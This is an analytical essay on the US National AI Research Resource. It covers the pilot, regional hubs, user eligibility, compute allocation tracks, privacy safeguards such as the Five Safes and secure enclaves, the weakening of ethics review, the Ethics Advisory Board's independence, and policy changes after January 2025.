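Academics could also be given access to large models more cheaply by letting them study existing ones. GovAI's *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommended letting researchers spend their NAIRR computing budgets on models they reach through an online interface. The centre estimated that a study of bias in GPT-3 needed less than $100 of computing, a figure Anthropic cited. Tens of thousands of such studies would cost about as much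 as training the model once. But this increases the dependence that worried the critics, because the model's owner decides what researchers can see and can withdraw access.

### The pilot and the regional hubs

The Task Force suggested an optional pilot to give the NAIRR a head start. The Program Management Office would pay existing computing centres for extra use, invite applications from AI researchers and close the pilot once the full NAIRR was operating in its second year. NSF launched a pilot in early 2024, but without the authorising law or the multi-agency funding that the full service needed. The pilot has become the main form of the NAIRR and was still running in September 2026, when NSF chose the operations centre that will take over some of its work.

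The argument about cloud companies continued after the pilot launched. In Marketplace's radio interview *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), a few months after the launch, Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, was still sceptical of the project's goals. Marketplace described the aim as making "gigantic and expensive AI models" available to academics, which is closer to GovAI's proposal than to a national machine for training new models.

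In August 2026 NSF added a $100 million programme of State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs. The hubs will be partnerships among state and local governments, universities, industry and philanthropy, and will give researchers, students and teachers more access to computing and data. Like the NAIRR, they spread resources among many owners, but on a far smaller scale. The programme's total budget is half the largest single award in the Task Force's plan. At the old rate of $53,000 per user over six years, it would cover about 1,900 people, though partners' contributions could raise that number.

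Several modest sites can add useful capacity, especially in places without a large computing centre, but they add little capability. At the prices Clark gave for 2022 and 2023, the entire hub programme's budget would cover one or two frontier training runs. He argued for an ambitious NAIRR because he expected costs to keep growing.

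## Who could use it, and the protections for privacy and civil rights

The NAIRR's capacity target allowed for 150,000 users, far fewer than everyone who might want computing time. In its final report, the NAIRR Task Force opened regular access to researchers, educators and students who are based in the United States and affiliated with one of these:

- an American university or college, including community colleges;
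- a non-profit organisation;
- a federal agency or federally funded research centre;
- a state, local or tribal agency;
- a start-up or small business that has won a federal research grant.

Eligibility would depend on where people work, not their citizenship, so a foreign student at an American university would qualify but an American at a foreign university would not. A second list of eligible users in the same report omits state, local and tribal agencies, as does the draft bill, though the bill would have let federal officials add new categories. The bill would also have waived a rule that often keeps start-ups with venture capital from counting as small businesses.

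Researchers at larger companies could use the NAIRR only at limited levels and for work in the public interest. In the interim report, the NAIRR Task Force had also required them to publish their results, but it did not repeat that condition in the final report's rules on access. This makes it harder to check whether their work serves the public interest.

### Two tracks for computing time

Eligible users would pay nothing for a basic share. They would receive credits to spend on computing and storage, either from a federal agency or through a peer-review track run by the Operating Entity. The NAIRR Task Force divided the second track by size and added an option to buy more:

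| Route | Typical use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Agency award | Computing for research that an agency supports | The agency, within a cap |
| Startup request | About $1,000 of computing, enough for one class for a semester | Operating Entity staff, in under two weeks |
| Research request | A significant AI research project | A review panel, meeting every quarter |
| Purchase | Extra time, or access for people who do not otherwise qualify | The Operating Entity, if there is room |

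Each agency's cap would depend on factors such as its support for AI research, the number of requests it received and what it contributed to the NAIRR. Counting contributions would give agencies a modest incentive to contribute.

The startup awards are small. The Task Force's budget set aside $375 million a year for roughly 150 million node-hours, which implies about $2.50 per node-hour. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 400 node-hours, or about 13 for each student in a class of 30, which is enough for exercises or for testing an idea.

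The larger awards would tend to favour people who are already well placed. Agencies could attach credits to their research grants, which helps those who win grants. Applicants making a research request would have to describe their funding and estimate their computing needs, which is easier for an experienced group. The Task Force tried to offset this by asking for particular attention to underserved communities, and it allowed top-ups because AI workloads are hard to predict. Much would still depend on the reviewers, because a panel that ranked proposals on merit alone could reproduce the divide the NAIRR was meant to narrow.

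Selling spare computing time would bring in money for more capacity. But the Task Force did not say whether paying customers from large companies would also have to show that their work was in the public interest, and the draft bill does not require it.

### The Five Safes and the two zones

Some of the most useful data for AI research is confidential, such as medical records and individual answers to government surveys. To control access to it, the NAIRR Task Force adopted the Five Safes, a framework that originated in the United Kingdom:

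- **Safe projects.** Reviewers approve each project and the people working on it.
- **Safe people.** Users sign security agreements, complete training and accept monitoring.
- **Safe settings.** The work takes place on a central platform that enforces the security rules.
- **Safe data.** Safeguards protect the data against theft and against re-identification, which means working out whom an anonymous record describes.
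- **Safe outputs.** Staff check and control what leaves the system, so that nobody takes out confidential information.

The final report applies the framework through two zones with different rules. NAIRR-Open would work like existing open-science networks, with a single login and few obstacles, and would suit classrooms and most research. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data, including health records and sensitive government information. It would consist of one or more *enclaves*, closed computing environments with a common set of security controls, and a specialised provider would run it and monitor its security.

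In May 2022 the Task Force had not yet decided whether the NAIRR would hold confidential data. By January 2023 it had decided to include such data, but it expected NAIRR-Secure to open later than NAIRR-Open because the legal questions would take time. Holding sensitive data also costs far more than holding open data.

### A request to use health records

A university team that wanted to train a model to predict kidney failure from hospital records would need separate approvals to use the computers and the data. To use the computers, the team would submit a research request. Reviewers would judge the scientific case and apply published criteria on privacy and civil rights.

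To use the records, the team's university would sign a data use agreement with the hospitals. This agreement typically covers who may publish what, who owns any new dataset or invention, and how the researchers must dispose of the data afterwards. If the team also wanted restricted data from a federal statistical agency, it would apply through the Standard Application Process, which all such agencies share. The NAIRR Task Force wanted the NAIRR to send researchers through existing approvals like these rather than create a way around them.

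Each team member would then complete the training, sign a security agreement and receive access to NAIRR-Secure. The team would run its code on records prepared to reduce the risk of re-identification, inside the enclave, where its work would be monitored. The team could not move the records to a faster machine in NAIRR-Open, where the security rules are looser.

The check on outputs would be the hardest step. Staff can remove any figure from a table of results that describes only two or three patients, but they cannot inspect a trained model in the same way, because its parameters may retain traces of individual records. The Task Force's interim report described model-inversion attacks, which try to extract sensitive training data from a finished model. The final report calls for staff to evaluate exports but does not set a test for models. The cautious course would be to release the study's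 findings and keep the model in the enclave, although this would make the work harder for other researchers to verify.

### Protections against discrimination

Privacy rules protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A model trained on that dataset can also harm people who are not in it, for example by learning from biased hiring decisions and then rejecting qualified applicants. The NAIRR Task Force proposed several safeguards against this kind of harm, most of which would also help protect privacy.

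The Operating Entity would publish acceptance criteria for every dataset, computer or tool added to the NAIRR, with stricter criteria where the risk to people's rights was higher. It would quarantine datasets with legal, ethical or discriminatory problems, and keep an archive of retired datasets so that researchers could study how biased data affects models. This is a sensible compromise, since deleting a flawed dataset would also remove the evidence of its flaws.

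All users would take training on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties before receiving access, and renew it every year. The Task Force recognised in its interim report that training has limits, because new uses of AI raise problems that researchers cannot reasonably foresee and in-depth training for everyone may not be feasible.

A public register would list each project's name, team, data, research questions, methods and expected results. Under the draft bill, officials would have updated it at least every three months. Journalists and advocacy groups could then spot a troubling project while it was still under way. However, the suggested entries do not include the outcome of any ethics review.

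The Task Force also made the Operating Entity responsible for diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in everything it did, from hiring to the choice of resources. Organisations bidding to run the NAIRR would need a strong diversity plan. The Task Force meant these duties to widen access and also saw them as a protection against biased systems.

### How the ethics review changed

The interim report was more demanding in several respects. In it, the NAIRR Task Force called for an ethics review, with help from external reviewers, of all resources in the NAIRR and all research done on it. Staff would have checked continuing projects regularly and, where feasible, tracked the long-term results of research. Before a higher-risk dataset was added, the communities it might affect would have reviewed it, even if it had built-in privacy protections.

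| Subject | Interim report, May 2022 | Final report, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | All resources and all research | Criteria and mechanisms for evaluating proposals, to be written later |
| Reviewers | External ethics reviewers | Operating Entity, with advice from an Ethics Advisory Board |
| Higher-risk datasets | Review by affected communities | Stricter acceptance criteria |
| Research on trustworthy AI | Resources set aside for it | A goal of the NAIRR, with no reserved share in the allocation rules |
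| User training | Before access, then every year | The same |
| Public project register | Not among the rights recommendations | Included |

The final version is easier to run. A full ethics review of every classroom exercise would waste time, and a delay of several months could discourage the inexperienced users the NAIRR was most meant to attract. But the Task Force could have exempted small, low-risk projects and kept a firm requirement for the rest. Instead, it left the new organisation to decide how much review to require.

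The draft bill is stricter than the main text of the final report. It would have required a review process for applications and audits of both the resources and the research, covering privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and trustworthiness. If Congress had passed it, the law would have restored much of the interim report's ethics review.

With the reserved resources gone, research on fairness or safety would have to compete with every other proposal for computing time. It might do well, since advancing trustworthy AI was one of the NAIRR's four goals, but that goal would not guarantee it any.

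### What outside groups contributed

In its *Nomination of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2021), the privacy research and advocacy group EPIC urged the Task Force to put significant resources into assessing and protecting privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The Task Force accepted the principle and wanted the Operating Entity to hire specialists in privacy and in the ethical and social effects of AI, and to plan for these issues within six months of starting work. But its chapter on safeguards sets aside no specific sum for them.

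The ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the researchers Kapoor, Kshirsagar and Narayanan also answered the first call for comments. Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the Center for Democracy and Technology also spoke at the Task Force's December 2021 session on privacy and civil rights, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton spoke to the Task Force in April 2022 about how to review AI research responsibly. Six weeks after Narayanan spoke, the members voted on an interim report that recommended a broad ethics review. The timing suggests that these sessions influenced the recommendation, but it could also have come from the members' own discussions or from other speakers.

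In the 2022 comments published by OSTP and NSF, ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small software companies, asked for the NAIRR to align with the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The final report tells the Operating Entity to consider that framework, but this is weak evidence that the association influenced the report, because a senior NIST official sat on the Task Force. The association also wanted clear rules on who is liable when an AI system causes harm, which the chapter on safeguards does not provide.

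Researchers concerned with AI safety responded to the second call, including GovAI and Yonadav Shavit with four co-authors. GovAI proposed letting researchers spend credits to use existing models online. This also has a safety advantage, because the owner can monitor use and does not have to release the model itself. The Task Force did not adopt the proposal as a policy, but left room for it by allowing credits to pay for "other services".

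### Dangerous capabilities

A model that protects privacy and treats every group equally can still be dangerous, for instance by helping people break into computer systems or make weapons. The NAIRR Task Force gave this risk much less attention than privacy or discrimination. It did name AI safety as a field the NAIRR could advance, and it included "AI risks and blind spots" among the subjects for the Ethics Advisory Board. The draft bill's review and audits would also have covered safety.

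The more detailed rules do not address the risk of hazardous models well. The Task Force defined NAIRR-Secure by the data it would protect, so a team training a hazardous model on public text could work in NAIRR-Open. The check on outputs is meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to test what a model can do. Larger requests would face closer review, but the Task Force described that review as mainly covering the proposed work, its funding and its computing needs.

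The rules on openness could even increase the risk. The Task Force wanted products developed with federal funds to be open source, with exceptions for small businesses and protected data but not for models that would be unsafe to release.

There was some reason for the lighter treatment, since few users could have trained anything more capable than what companies were building with the computing the NAIRR would offer them. This argument is weaker for teams that adapt an existing model, which takes far less computing than training a new one. A short safety test before releasing the most capable models would have added little work for most users.

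### The independence of the Ethics Advisory Board

Many of these safeguards depend on the Ethics Advisory Board. Its members would include experts in privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and ethics, and represent users, scientific societies, advocacy groups and government. They would help write the criteria for proposals, evaluate how researchers used the NAIRR, advise on the fairness of its data and training, and handle complaints.

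The NAIRR Task Force called its advisory boards independent, but the Operating Entity would choose this board's members and provide its staff. The board could not stop a project, and the Operating Entity could overrule its objections to a dataset. Federal officials would see the board's annual written advice and could step in, though possibly months later.

The workload is another weakness. Six to eight people, required to meet only twice a year, could not examine every research request when review panels met every quarter. They could write good criteria and review the hardest cases, but the Operating Entity's staff would have to apply the criteria day to day and decide which cases were hard.

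The draft bill would have fixed part of this by giving a federal official the final choice of members. But it would also have exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, allowing it to meet behind closed doors. A board that hears complaints needs some privacy, but that only justifies closing particular sessions. Public meetings would have been especially useful because the board could not block anything, so its influence would have come mainly from publicity.

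### The safeguards after January 2025

When NSF launched the pilot in 2024, it kept a separate secure track, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. However, NSF does not require the operations centre to have an Ethics Advisory Board. The elected User Forum can raise ethical concerns, but it represents NAIRR users, not the people their research might affect.

The Task Force also relied on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles published by the Biden White House in October 2022 that includes protection from algorithmic discrimination and a right to human alternatives to automated systems. The Blueprint had no legal force, and the Task Force asked the Operating Entity only to "consider" it when writing policies. The draft bill does not mention it. Its influence on the NAIRR therefore depended on officials who supported it, and a new administration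 took office in January 2025.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. After that, an operator working under a federal agreement could hardly take on the broad diversity duty that the Task Force had proposed. Efforts to reach small colleges or states with little computing are easier to reconcile with the order, since they can select by institution or place rather than by race or sex.

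Confidential data has firmer protection because much of that protection comes from existing law. Hospitals must follow health privacy law no matter who runs the NAIRR, and federal statistical agencies must follow their own confidentiality statutes. The draft bill would have given the ethics board, the project register and the research audits a similar legal basis, but Congress did not enact it.
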